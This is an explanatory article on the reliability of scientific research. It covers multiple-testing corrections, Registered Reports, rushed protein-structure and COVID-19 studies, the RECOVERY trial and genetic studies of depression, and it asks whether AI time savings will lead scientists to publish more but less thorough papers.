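Corrections for multiple testing adjust the threshold to the number of tests. The strictest common one, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by that number, so a laboratory testing 10,000 hypotheses would accept only p-values below 0.000005. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. A milder method limits the **false discovery rate**, the expected share of false findings among the positives. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit equal to the target share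 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. The laboratory accepts the largest p-value that is under its limit and all smaller ones.

For the 10,000 hypotheses, with studies of the original size and no bias or shared flaws, the options compare roughly as follows:

| What the laboratory reports | True findings | False findings | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every result below 0.05 | 160 | 490 | 25% |
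| Only results below 0.005 | 100 | 49 | 67% |
| Results within a 5% false discovery rate | 35 | 2 | 95% |
| Results that pass Bonferroni | 8 | 0 | over 99% |
| Results below 0.05 in two runs | 128 | 25 | 84% |

A stricter threshold raises the share of positive findings that are true but reduces the number of true findings. Larger studies can recover the lost ones. To use the 0.005 threshold and keep 80% power, the laboratory would need samples about 70% larger in all 10,000 studies. That would take as much data as 7,000 additional tests, and 77% of the positive findings would be true. Repeating the positives takes 650 tests and gives a share of 84%, because the laboratory retests only hypotheses that have already passed once. A strict threshold makes more sense when a second round of data is impossible or very expensive to collect. Geneticists, who can test a million variants in one study,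 adopted a far stricter threshold than 0.05.

Corrections for multiple testing work only if someone knows how many tests were run. Ioannidis noted that readers usually cannot find out how much searching preceded a reported result. Software could help, since a program that runs every test can also count them. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the example of an automated system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight and finds about 100 effects by chance alone. It proposes building false discovery rate control into the system, so that the correction does not depend on code that a language model writes for each experiment.

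No significance threshold removes a flaw that the findings share. A contaminated sample can produce a p-value of one in a billion, and all 100 flawed findings in the example might pass a Bonferroni correction. Kamitani and Shirakawa likewise argue that corrections and preregistration repair the damage from trying many analyses, but that only independent verification helps when the answers have leaked into the analysis.

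### Accepting papers before the results are known

Selective reporting is hard to detect afterwards, so some journals try to remove the incentive for it. In a Registered Report, researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. Reviewers judge the plan, and if the journal accepts it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it. Researchers may add unplanned analyses, but they cannot replace the planned ones with them.

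Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis in the paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Like the share of significant claims in SCORE (nine in ten), the 96% is too high to be an accurate record of everything psychologists tested. The 44% in Registered Reports is more plausible. If those studies had 80% power and no bias, about half of their hypotheses were true. That is far above the 7–20% estimated from replication projects. Perhaps researchers choose likelier hypotheses for Registered Reports, or nobody has measured the share of true hypotheses well.

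Selective reporting may not explain the whole gap between 96% and 44%. Researchers weren't randomly assigned to a format, and some may have chosen a Registered Report because they doubted the hypothesis or wanted to repeat a contested study. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) describes two other comparisons with smaller gaps. In the first, 64% of preregistered papers and 79% of ordinary papers had positive results, and in the second, 48% and 66% did. Both included studies that were preregistered without a journal's promise to publish. In the first comparison, the median effect was also less than half as large in the preregistered papers.

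Registered Reports would be a clumsy way to publish the results of a mass search. The automated laboratory would have to submit 10,000 plans, and journals would print 9,350 null results. McElreath and Smaldino warn that publishing so many null results could crowd out the hypotheses that had passed a first screening. They concede, however, that their model leaves out the effort researchers waste by repeating each other's unpublished failures. The laboratory could instead put all its first-round results in a public database and use Registered Reports for the 650 repeats, where a null result is most informative.

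### When volume raises reliability

If the laboratory honestly repeated every positive result once, its base rate could fall to about 0.7% and it would still match the 64% it achieved before automation, so it has room to test many unlikely ideas. This margin shrinks quickly when errors are not independent. If 1% of false hypotheses pass every test because of a shared flaw, the base rate has to stay above about 3%. Selective reporting also shrinks the margin, unless people with no stake in the answer repeat the studies.

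The comparison so far also slightly overstates the benefit of automation. Without automating, the laboratory could have repeated its original 125 positives with 125 additional tests. It would then have had 64 true findings and about 2 false ones, so 97% of its findings would have been true. With automation and one round of repeats, it has 128 true findings, and 84% of its findings are true. The larger search doubles the number of true findings, but the gain in reliability comes from the repeats. Automation therefore makes findings more reliable only if it leads a laboratory to repeat work that it would otherwise have published after one test, or to run larger studies than it could before. Fields like psychology, where researchers seldom repeat studies, could become much more reliable this way.

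## Did earlier gains in speed or scale improve research?

Before today's AI, scientists sometimes worked much faster or tested far more hypotheses than usual, and in a few cases other researchers later measured the quality of the results. Three of those cases are structural biologists racing to publish protein structures, doctors rushing out COVID-19 studies, and geneticists moving from studying a handful of genes to the whole genome.

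### Racing to solve protein structures

Structural biologists mostly work out the three-dimensional shape of a protein by X-ray crystallography. They grow crystals of the protein, expose them to X-rays and build a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. Growing better crystals and fitting the model more patiently improve the structure, but they take time, and a rival may publish first. Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine from Northwestern University's business school, reports that projects that publish second are nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal and get 21% fewer citations.

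Structural biology is one of the few fields where the quality of a single result can be scored objectively. Scientists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which runs the same software checks on all of them. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) combines three measures from these checks into one index: how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model predicts a tenth of the data that the scientist set aside, and how many of the protein's building blocks sit at implausible angles. The index measures how well the scientist did the work, not how important the protein is. Hill and Stein applied it to 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive.

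They could not observe which scientists feared a rival, so they inferred competition in two ways. First, they counted a race whenever two teams had worked on near-identical proteins and the losing team had deposited its structure before the winner's became public. About 8% of the structures from ordinary laboratories were in such a race. Second, they estimated how attractive each protein looked beforehand by predicting its citations from facts known at the start, such as its source organism and the number of earlier papers about it.

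Hill and Stein then compared very attractive proteins (the 90th percentile) with unattractive ones (the 10th). The attractive ones were about 60% more likely to be in a race. An unattractive protein typically took 1.8 years from X-ray data to deposit, and teams finished attractive ones two and a half months sooner. The attractive proteins' structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, so the average one scored worse than roughly three-quarters of the unattractive ones. Among projects led by the same scientist, the quality gap was still about half a standard deviation, so it did not arise only because careless scientists chose popular proteins.

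Important proteins might be harder to solve, but adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the gap by only a tenth. The structural genomics consortia, publicly funded groups that aimed to cover as many different protein shapes as possible, provide a better test. They wrote papers about only a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other laboratories, so their scientists had much less to gain from coming first. If important proteins were merely harder, the quality of the consortia's structures should have fallen as steeply as other laboratories' did as proteins became more important, but it fell about 40% as steeply. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, 0.4 standard deviations, to competition.

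The consortia were also faster, averaging 0.6 years from collecting X-ray data to depositing a structure, compared with 1.7 years for other laboratories. Much of this lead came from not having to draft a paper first, and the consortia also had larger teams and somewhat simpler proteins. But while other laboratories worked faster on the most attractive proteins, the consortia took slightly longer on those than on the rest.

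The argument's weakest point is that structures known to have been in a race were no worse, on average, than the rest. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the competition they expect, which recorded races measure poorly. They therefore also ran a survey experiment, asking 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They told some that a rival was almost certainly working on it and others that probably nobody was. Those who expected a rival planned to submit after 11 months, and the others after 17. Those who expected a rival also scored lower for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, but only by 3.4%. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed answered similarly. Only a tenth of the scientists contacted replied, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are.

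Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, but the first improved version took an average of 3.1 years to appear. Improved versions usually needed new crystals, so they cost about as much as starting from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The upper figure is hard to accept as a cost of racing because it counts every repeated structure, including those that brought no improvement.

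Replication projects had shown how often findings fail to replicate, but had not compared scientists under strong and weak pressure to publish first. The consortia come close to providing that comparison, which suggests that the pressure does harm.

### COVID-19 papers in the spring of 2020

Journals normally take months to accept a paper. In early 2020 they accepted studies of COVID-19 in days. Jung, Di Santo and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research*, found 686 clinical papers on the disease published by mid-May 2020. They matched 539 of them with an ordinary paper from the same journal, with the same type of study, published about a year earlier. The median time from submission to acceptance was 13 days for the COVID-19 papers and 110 days for the others. Two reviewers scored each paper against standard checklists, with these average results:

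| Type of study | COVID-19 papers | Matched ordinary papers |
|---|---|---|
| Case series, which describe patients without a comparison group (out of 5) | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Cohort studies, which follow groups over time (out of 8) | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Case–control studies, which compare people with and without a condition (out of 8) | 5.4 | 6.6 |

One of the largest differences was in patient follow-up, which reviewers judged long enough in 57% of the COVID-19 case series and 97% of the ordinary ones. Part of this gap was unavoidable, since nobody could report one-year outcomes for a disease that was a few months old. The two groups also came from different regions, with 70% of the matched COVID-19 papers from Asia or Oceania, compared with 31% of the ordinary papers. The checklists rate methods, so a paper with a low score can still be right.

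Quinn, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Following the science?*, compared COVID-19 papers with other papers that the same four leading medical journals published in the same months. They rated the risk of bias as low in 33% of the COVID-19 papers and 73% of the others. Randomised trials made up 11% of the COVID-19 papers and 53% of the rest, but a gap in risk of bias remained after they adjusted for the type of study. Seven of the 54 COVID-19 papers later needed a retraction or a major correction, while none of the other papers did. *Scientific quality of COVID-19 and SARS CoV-2 publications* also compared papers within top journals and found the COVID-19 research weaker.

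It is harder to show that quick acceptance caused the low quality. Jung and colleagues report that case series and cohort studies accepted in under 13 days scored lower than those accepted more slowly. But the numbers in that analysis add up to 756 papers, more than all their COVID-19 papers, so it seems to include papers on other subjects too. If so, it mostly repeats the comparison between COVID-19 and other research. The emergency may explain both the speed and the quality, if journals accepted weak papers quickly because doctors were desperate for any information.

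Many of the trials that did randomise patients were too small to answer their question. Early reports had promoted hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, and by the end of June 2020 a public registry listed 230 COVID-19 trials of it. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* pooled 28 trials of the two related drugs, covering 10,319 patients. Two large trials enrolled 6,569 of those patients, so the other 26 averaged about 144 each. If a quarter of untreated patients die, a trial of 144 people has an 80% chance of detecting the benefit only if the drug cuts deaths to about 8%, which hardly any drug does.

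### How RECOVERY was both fast and reliable

The larger of the two big trials was RECOVERY (Randomised Evaluation of COVID-19 Therapy), which a team at the University of Oxford ran in British hospitals. According to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, recruitment began nine days after the team submitted its protocol. Between 19 March and 8 June 2020, 176 National Health Service organisations enrolled 11,303 patients. On 16 June the team announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. Treatment guidelines had been divided on steroids, with many advising against them.

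The final report, by Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021), compares 2,104 patients who received dexamethasone with 4,321 who received usual care. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the dexamethasone group and 25.7% of the usual-care group had died. The benefit was largest for patients on mechanical ventilators, of whom 29.3% died with the drug and 41.4% without it. Among patients who needed no oxygen, a slightly higher share died with dexamethasone than without, though that difference could be due to chance.

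RECOVERY was reliable first because it assigned treatment at random. Doctors tend to give steroids to the patients who worry them most, so simply comparing treated and untreated patients would mislead. A website assigned the treatment after the doctor had enrolled the patient, which stopped doctors from steering particular patients towards the drug. Everyone then knew who was taking what, which can distort judgements about symptoms, but the team chose death as the main outcome, which leaves little room for opinion.

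RECOVERY was fast because it left out many of the steps in a conventional trial. Buccheri, James and colleagues, some of whom worked on RECOVERY, describe its design in *Large simple randomized controlled trials* (2025). Patients received a three-page leaflet instead of a long consent form, and hospital staff trained themselves in 20 minutes. Staff filled in one page when a patient joined and one at the end. The patient's National Health Service number linked these forms to national records, which supplied the remaining information and an independent check on who had died. Conventional trials often send people to compare forms with hospital notes, but RECOVERY's design made this unnecessary.

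The team also tested several drugs in a single trial. *Study‐design in pandemics* calls this a platform trial. One protocol covers every treatment, and investigators can drop drugs that fail or add new ones without starting another trial. One group of patients on usual care can serve as the comparison for several drugs, so the trial needs fewer patients than separate trials would.

The committee in charge decided the sample size without knowing the results. It calculated that about 2,000 patients on dexamethasone and 4,000 on usual care would give at least 90% power to detect a fall in the death rate from 20% to 16%, using a significance threshold of 0.01, which is stricter than usual. Recruitment to the dexamethasone group stopped once the group had passed 2,000 patients. The announcement came before the last recruits had reached day 28, but the final analysis, with outcomes for 99.9% of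 patients, supported it.

One awkward point in the report is that the team decided to adjust for age after seeing some of the data, when it noticed that the patients on dexamethasone were, by chance, 1.1 years older on average. The adjustment is reasonable because age strongly affects the risk of dying, and the team also published the unadjusted results. But it mattered, since the adjusted p-value is below 0.001, while a simple comparison of the raw death rates gives about 0.015.

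RECOVERY was just as useful for identifying treatments that didn't work. *Current COVID-19 treatments* reports that 27.0% of the trial's patients on hydroxychloroquine died, compared with 25.0% on usual care. Convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of recovered patients' blood, did not reduce deaths either. In *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, which covers 11,558 patients, 24% died in both groups. By April 2023 the trial had enrolled over 48,000 people and, by Buccheri and colleagues' count, produced 13 results that changed medical practice. It could have been faster still if more patients had joined. Gkekas, Ronaldson and colleagues (2025), in *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*, estimate that only about 15% of eligible patients took part.

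### From a few genes to the whole genome

Depression runs in families. *Epigenetic Modifications of Major Depressive Disorder* cites an analysis of twin studies that puts the genetic contribution at 37%. Researchers looking for the genes responsible at first picked candidates for biological reasons. Many antidepressants act on serotonin, for instance, so a gene that helps move serotonin between nerve cells was an obvious choice. A team compared how often a variant of the gene occurred in patients, often a few hundred, and in healthy people.

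By 2013 researchers had tested almost 200 genes this way, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, and few groups agreed with each other. Of the 26 genes with pooled analyses, seven reached significance. Chance would produce only one or two, but publication bias could explain the difference. For the best-known variant, in the serotonin transporter gene, the review lists five pooled analyses, three of them significant. The largest combined 39 studies and 6,836 patients but had a statistical power of only 66%. The power of the other four ranged from 10% to 52%.

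In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most studied candidate genes for depression in samples of 62,000 to 443,000 people. As a group, the candidates were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. Researchers had published many papers on effects that were absent or far too small for the original studies to detect.

Some researchers defend the candidate genes. *Significance of risk polymorphisms for depression depends on stress exposure* argues that variants in these genes may matter only in people who have lived through severe stress, so a study that ignores stress would miss their effect. The idea is biologically plausible, but it gives researchers many more combinations of gene and stress to try. Border and colleagues also tested for such interactions and found no clear evidence of them.

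Genome-wide association studies test hundreds of thousands of variants or more, so researchers don't have to guess which ones matter. Because the genome contains roughly a million independent common variants, researchers accept only p-values below 5 × 10⁻⁸, the Bonferroni limit for a million tests. To detect an effect of a given size with the same power, a study needs about five times as many participants at this threshold as at 0.05. Journals also came to expect findings to be replicated in a separate group of people.

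At first, this approach found nothing for depression. In 2013 an international consortium compared more than 9,000 patients with a similar number of healthy people, and no variant passed the threshold. A few years later, *Epigenetic Modifications of Major Depressive Disorder* still counted the method as a failure. But a study that is too small does much less damage if it finds nothing than if it reports a gene. Geneticists responded by pooling more data, and in 2019 David Howard and colleagues analysed 807,553 people and identified 102 variants, of which 87 held up in a separate sample of 1.3 million.

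Testing far more hypotheses therefore went together with much better replication, but it did not produce a clear explanation of depression. Each variant changes risk only slightly, and it is often unclear which gene it affects. Many participants in the largest samples reported their own diagnosis, so some variants may relate more to general distress than to depression. The new findings are more reliable than the old ones, but it is harder to claim that they are more important.

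### What separated the good outcomes from the bad

RECOVERY's investigators saved time on forms, training and site visits, and the structural genomics consortia saved time on manuscripts, none of which protected the results from error. By contrast, crystallographers racing their rivals seem to have spent less time on their crystals and models, and many early COVID-19 studies lacked long follow-up or a comparison group. An AI system that fills in trial records would speed up research as RECOVERY did. A system that helps a scientist beat a rival by a month might not, depending on how she uses the extra time.

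Rewards differed as well. Consortium scientists did not need to be first, and RECOVERY's team would have published a null result, as it did for hydroxychloroquine. Candidate-gene researchers could easily publish a positive result from a small sample and leave a null one unpublished. A genome-wide study makes this harder, because everyone knows roughly how many variants the researchers tested. Scientists can also limit competition through their own customs. Crystallographers once let the team that had crystallised a protein solve its structure without competition from others. Hill and Stein say the custom became too hard to enforce as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarce.

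The successful projects also put their extra capacity into one large effort. The 26 small hydroxychloroquine trials together enrolled about 3,750 patients, more than the number who received usual care in RECOVERY's test of the drug. Most of these trials were too small to show on their own whether the drug worked. Geneticists made progress on depression only after groups that might have published separately combined their samples.

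These lessons come from three cases, chosen because someone had measured the quality of the results, and fields where that is possible may be unusual. Each case also has other possible explanations. RECOVERY depended on a national health service with one patient number per person, and a similar design might have gone slowly elsewhere. Genotyping became much cheaper while geneticists tightened their standards, so it is hard to say how much the stricter standards achieved on their own. The measures of quality also differ. The protein index shows how well a model fits its data, the COVID-19 checklists assess methods, and only the genetic studies directly tested whether findings held up in new data.

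No one counted the useful findings that hasty work produced, either. The early COVID-19 papers were weak, but doctors treating patients in April 2020 had little else to read. Jung and colleagues credit the papers with quickly describing the disease's symptoms and suggesting drugs for later trials to test.

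## Will scientists use the time AI saves to do better work?

When an AI tool saves a scientist a day's work each week, she can use the day to make her current study more convincing, or she can finish the study sooner and start the next. The scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed said they put most of the saved time back into research, which could mean either. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that the average saving of nearly seven hours a week covers only scientists who said they saved time, so it slightly overstates the average for all scientists surveyed.

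In *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model to find out which choice benefits scientists more. They assumed the kind of AI enthusiasts hope for, which saves time, costs almost nothing and adds no errors. Any harm in the model therefore comes from how scientists respond to working faster.

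### When to stop improving a paper

The model is based on work in ecology. A bird picking berries from a bush finds them more slowly the longer it stays. In 1976 the biologist Eric Charnov showed that the bird should leave when its rate of finding berries drops to the average it can achieve across all bushes, counting the time spent flying between them. If the bushes are closer together, the average rises, and the bird should leave each bush sooner, with more berries still on it.

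In the model, a researcher moves between projects in much the same way. Each project begins with a **discovery time**, *s*, in which she forms a hypothesis, runs experiments and looks at the first data. She then learns the **project value**, *v*, which is what the project would contribute if she developed it completely. She can drop it and start another, or publish it. Publishing takes a fixed amount of **required work**, *a*, such as making figures and formatting the manuscript. She can add **discretionary development**, *b*, such as follow-up experiments, deeper statistical analysis or clearer prose, though each extra hour adds less than the one before. The paper's thoroughness, *z*(*b*), is the share of the project's value that she has captured.

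The researcher tries to gain as much value per hour as possible over a long career. Her best achievable rate is λ:

λ = average value captured per project / (*s* + average time spent developing a project)

This rate is also the **opportunity cost of time**, the value she gives up by working on one project for another hour instead of moving on. Like the bird, she should stop improving a paper when another hour would add less than λ. That point is where *v* × *z*′(*b*) = λ, with *z*′ the rate at which extra work makes the paper more thorough. She should also drop any project that would yield less than λ per hour even if she developed it in the best way.

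### How speeding up each step changes her choices

If AI shortens discovery time, researchers become choosier, because abandoning a mediocre project and looking for a better one takes less time. They also become less thorough, because their time is more valuable and they spend less of it improving each paper.

If AI shortens required work, she again becomes less thorough, but she also becomes less choosy. Her time becomes more valuable, which counts against weak projects, but those projects also become quicker to publish. Duede and colleagues prove that the second effect always outweighs the first. If required work falls by one hour, she saves a full hour on the weakest project she publishes. The rise in λ, the value of her time, offsets only part of that saving, because she spreads the gain over the whole interval between publications, and developing her weakest paper takes less time than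 that.

When AI speeds up optional work such as follow-up analysis, a scientist becomes more thorough, because an hour of that work improves the paper more than it used to. The value of using that hour elsewhere also rises, but by a smaller proportion, since she spends only part of her time on optional work. Whether she also becomes choosier depends on how quickly the returns to extra work diminish.

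### An example with numbers

Suppose every project has a value of 1 and takes a fixed *T* months for discovery and required work combined. After *b* months of extra work, a paper's thoroughness is 1 − *e*^(−*b*). One extra month gives 63% of the value, two months 86% and three months 95%. The researcher's value per month is (1 − *e*^(−*b*)) / (*T* + *b*), which is highest when *e*^*b* = 1 + *T* + *b*.

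With *T* at four months, the best *b* is about 1.94 months. At that point, further work on the paper adds value at a rate of 0.144 per month, which equals her average over the whole project, so she moves on. The table shows what happens when AI makes one part of her work, or all of it, four times faster.

| Situation | Months of extra work per paper | Thoroughness | Papers in 100 months | Total value in 100 months |
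|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (*T* = 4) | 1.94 | 86% | 17 | 14 |
| Faster fixed work (*T* = 1) | 1.15 | 68% | 47 | 32 |
| Faster extra work (*T* = 4) | 0.75 | 95% | 21 | 20 |
| Both | 0.48 | 86% | 67 | 58 |

Speeding up the fixed part of research produces nearly three times as many papers and about 2.2 times as much total value, but each paper is worse. Speeding up the optional part produces better papers but a smaller gain in total value. When AI speeds up everything equally, thoroughness does not change, because the trade-off between spending more time on this paper and starting the next stays the same. In this example, thoroughness falls only if AI speeds up the fixed part more than the optional part.

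In many laboratories today, AI probably saves time on reading and writing but not on experiments. Liao and colleagues found that scientists use ChatGPT mostly for reading and writing, while a follow-up experiment to rule out another explanation still takes as long as cells take to grow. In computational fields AI can also run the extra checks, so papers there might stay as thorough as before or improve. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the Google survey, told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that computational researchers can test a hypothesis without leaving the computer.

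The example assumes that all projects are equally valuable, so it leaves out the researcher's choice of which ones to publish. Suppose half of all projects are worth 1 and half are worth 3, each needs one month of required work, and AI cuts discovery time from four months to one. Before the change, the researcher does best by publishing both kinds. Afterwards, she does best by publishing only the more valuable kind. The thoroughness of those papers falls from 92% to 83%, but the average published paper is worth about 2.5 instead of 1.7 because she no longer publishes the weaker ones. Duede and colleagues conclude that AI will push scientists to do more, less well, but in this case readers would get better papers on average.

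Being less selective about what to publish isn't always bad. Duede and colleagues expect fields that depend on fieldwork to publish a larger share of their investigations, because AI mostly speeds up analysis and writing in those fields. Some of the additional papers would report null results that now go unpublished, which would reduce publication bias.

### Are less thorough papers a problem?

In the model, the researcher's reward equals the scientific value she produces, so when she cuts corners to start the next project, science gains as well. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, takes this view in Li's news report *科学家使用大型语言模型将“做得更多，质量更差”* (2026), whose title means that scientists using language models will do more, but worse. He argues that more output may justify less polishing. Whether he is right depends on which work researchers skip. Little is lost if they give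 up elegant prose, but discretionary work also includes the sensitivity analyses and the search for counter-examples that test whether a result is robust. If researchers drop those first, more of the published findings will be false, and the model does not account for the harm false findings do.

The model also leaves out the time it takes to read papers. In the example, a reader has to read 47 papers instead of 17 to collect the extra value. If she can read only 17, she learns about 20% less than before, because each paper is less complete. Search tools and AI summaries may let her cover more, but she still has to decide which papers to trust. Referees have the same problem. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago who edits two journals, told Li that submissions to them had increased ninefold and that more than 90% were what he called AI-generated slop. Two journals are a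 small sample, and the flawless AI assumed in the model would not write slop, but even good papers take time to assess.

Universities and journals do not reward scientists purely for scientific value, either. If every paper, however thin, also earned its author credit equal to half the value of a fully developed project, cutting the fixed time in the example from four months to one would lower thoroughness from 77% to 40%. Total value would rise 1.9 times instead of 2.2. Rewarding paper counts therefore makes the decline in thoroughness much steeper. Carl Bergstrom, one of the model's four creators, blamed the result on a system that values the number of papers over their quality, but the researchers in his model cut back on thoroughness even without such a system.

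Duede and colleagues also assume that institutions won't change. They argue that this is reasonable in the short run because scientists change their habits faster than universities change their rules, but it becomes less reasonable the longer AI is in use. Bergstrom himself wants tenure committees to read a candidate's five best papers and ignore how many the candidate has published.

The effect the model predicts is plausible, but the model doesn't show how large it is. Scientists who use AI do publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, according to *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024). However, productive scientists may also be quicker to adopt AI, and a paper count doesn't measure how thorough the papers are. Some scientists would also refuse to publish a half-finished study even if they would benefit from publishing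 it.

### Rivals who also have AI

The researcher in the model has no competitors. Suppose that, on average, rivals publish the same finding first once every ten months of work, and that she then gets nothing and starts again. With a fixed time of four months, her best thoroughness falls from 86% to 81%, because extra work gives rivals more time to publish first. If everyone has AI, so that her fixed time is one month and her rivals also work four times faster, her best thoroughness falls to about 56%, compared with 68% if she had AI and no rivals. If AI also made her extra work four times faster, her best thoroughness would return to 81%.

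Leonid Tiokhin, Minhua Yan and Thomas Morgan studied such races in 2021 with a simulation. In it, scientists choose how much data to collect before they publish, and successful habits spread, much as in Smaldino and McElreath's model. Rewarding whoever came first led scientists to use smaller samples, which made their findings less reliable. The effect was weaker when studies took more effort to set up, because collecting more data then added relatively little to the total work. AI that makes studies easier to start would remove some of that protection. The same pressure appears in the model of Duede and colleagues, where a shorter fixed time makes researchers move on sooner.

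Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan also tested remedies. Results improved when scientists who came second still received a good share of the credit. Several journals now offer this kind of "scoop protection" by agreeing to consider a paper even if a rival has just published the same finding. Large rewards for negative results instead made samples smaller, presumably because a quick, inconclusive study was then well rewarded too. The researchers also warned that faster journal decisions could encourage weaker research.

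Outside simulations, the best evidence that races lower quality remains Hill and Stein's study of protein structures.

### More papers, but more progress?

Gans's argument assumes that more total value on paper becomes more scientific progress. In *Could AI slow science?*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) doubt this. They point out that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed by any available measure. They call this the production-progress paradox, and compare producing papers faster to adding lanes to a highway when cars are queuing at a toll booth.

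They offer five pieces of evidence:

- Papers that redirect their field make up a shrinking share of the total, according to a disputed measure based on citations.
- The number of distinct phrases in paper titles, a rough sign of new ideas, stopped growing in the early 2000s.
- Scientists asked to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, although far more people and money were at work by then.
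- In 1970 about 90% of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize were less than 20 years old. By 2015 only about half were.
- Computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy have improved at a steady or declining rate while the number of researchers working on them has multiplied.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that each measure is flawed. The increasing age of Nobel-winning work, for instance, may mean that important discoveries have become rarer, but it could also mean that people take longer to recognise them or that more discoveries are waiting for a fixed number of prizes. They also admit that the evidence is much clearer about progress per researcher than about progress overall. If a larger workforce makes discoveries at the same pace as a smaller one did, science has become less efficient but has not slowed down.

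People who expect AI to help science cite some of the same evidence. They argue that the easy discoveries are gone and each new one takes more work, so science needs cheap AI labour. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can explain at most part of the slowdown, because new tools keep opening fields where easy discoveries remain. Physicists in the 1890s thought their subject was nearly complete, shortly before relativity and quantum theory.

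Their own explanation is that scientists publish too many papers. A scientist can read only so many, so when too many new ones appear, she returns to the famous ones and misses unfamiliar ideas. They cite research by Johan Chu and James Evans, which found that in fields with many papers, the most-cited works become entrenched and new papers rarely join them. Career incentives add to the problem, because a risky project may produce one paper after years of work while a safe one reliably produces several. If this is right, readers' limited attention matters more than anything in the model of Duede and colleagues, and the papers that provide the extra value in the second row of the table would mostly go unread.

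The evidence on whether AI pushes scientists toward safer projects is mixed. Most scientists in the Google survey said AI had given them broader and more ambitious research agendas, but about half also said it encouraged safer projects in their own work, Gamble reports. Both can be true if AI suggests bold ideas but makes routine ones quicker to finish.

Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that AI will produce answers without understanding. They give the example of William Thurston, who proved the most important theorems in foliation theory so quickly that other mathematicians left the field. Interesting questions remained, but few people could follow his proofs, and little credit was left to win. AI could have the same effect on many fields at once. It could also keep wrong theories in use for longer. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe kept their predictions accurate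 by adding more and more small circles to the planets' paths, and a model that predicts well without explaining why may also hide the need for a better theory.

One reader of the essay objected that it describes the language models of July 2025, while the AI leaders it criticises were talking about very different future systems. That objection is stronger now. Hall reports that by September 2026 AI had solved open problems in mathematics, which is progress by most definitions and not just production. Mathematicians still have to understand the proofs, so the worry about Thurston's field remains, but an AI that could explain its results well would ease that too. Narayanan and Kapoor also remarked that progress in AI research itself seemed mostly flat, despite researchers who co-author close to 100 papers a year, but that no longer looks right.

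The overproduction of papers could have one good effect. Universities count papers because a paper used to take a lot of work, so they could learn something about a scientist from the count. Once anyone can produce a hundred a year, they can learn very little from it, and hiring committees may have to judge scientists in some other way.

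## What has happened to published research since scientists adopted AI?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so researchers can now compare several years of papers from before and after. Duede and colleagues used a model to predict that scientists would publish more papers and make each one less thorough. Several large studies have since found an increase in papers, although researchers disagree about its size.

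Quality is harder to study. Most of the studies measure how much scientists publish, how easy their prose is to read, how often others cite them or whether a journal accepts their work. None of these measures shows whether a finding is true, and none of the studies repeated AI-assisted research with new data, as SCORE did for older papers. Some researchers tested reliability more directly by checking whether cited papers exist, whether health studies allowed for chance findings, and whether machine-learning models predict as well as their makers reported.

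### How many more papers?

Few scientists say when they have used AI. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, cite an estimate that 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose help from a language model. They also cite a finding that disclosure lowers a paper's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, which gives authors a reason not to disclose. Researchers studying AI's effects therefore usually have to infer its use from the text of papers.

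In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how scientists' output changed after they adopted AI. They used 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before journal review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words in the two versions. They used the differences to estimate how much of each later abstract a language model had written. They dated each author's adoption of AI to the month of the first abstract above a certain threshold, then compared adopters with similar scientists who showed no sign of using AI. Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN.

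The detector analyzes only abstracts and cannot identify which co-author used AI. It misses scientists who heavily edit AI-generated text or use AI only to write code.

*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) pointed out a bigger problem with how the team dated adoption. Suppose a scientist posts one paper a month on average, with random ups and downs, and the detector flags one paper in ten at random. The month before her first flagged paper must contain no flagged papers. Months with few papers are more likely to have none flagged, so her average for that month is only 0.9 papers. The months after the first flag can contain flagged papers, so her average returns to one. Her output therefore seems to rise by 11%, although nothing has changed. If the detector flags three papers in ten, the false rise is 43%.

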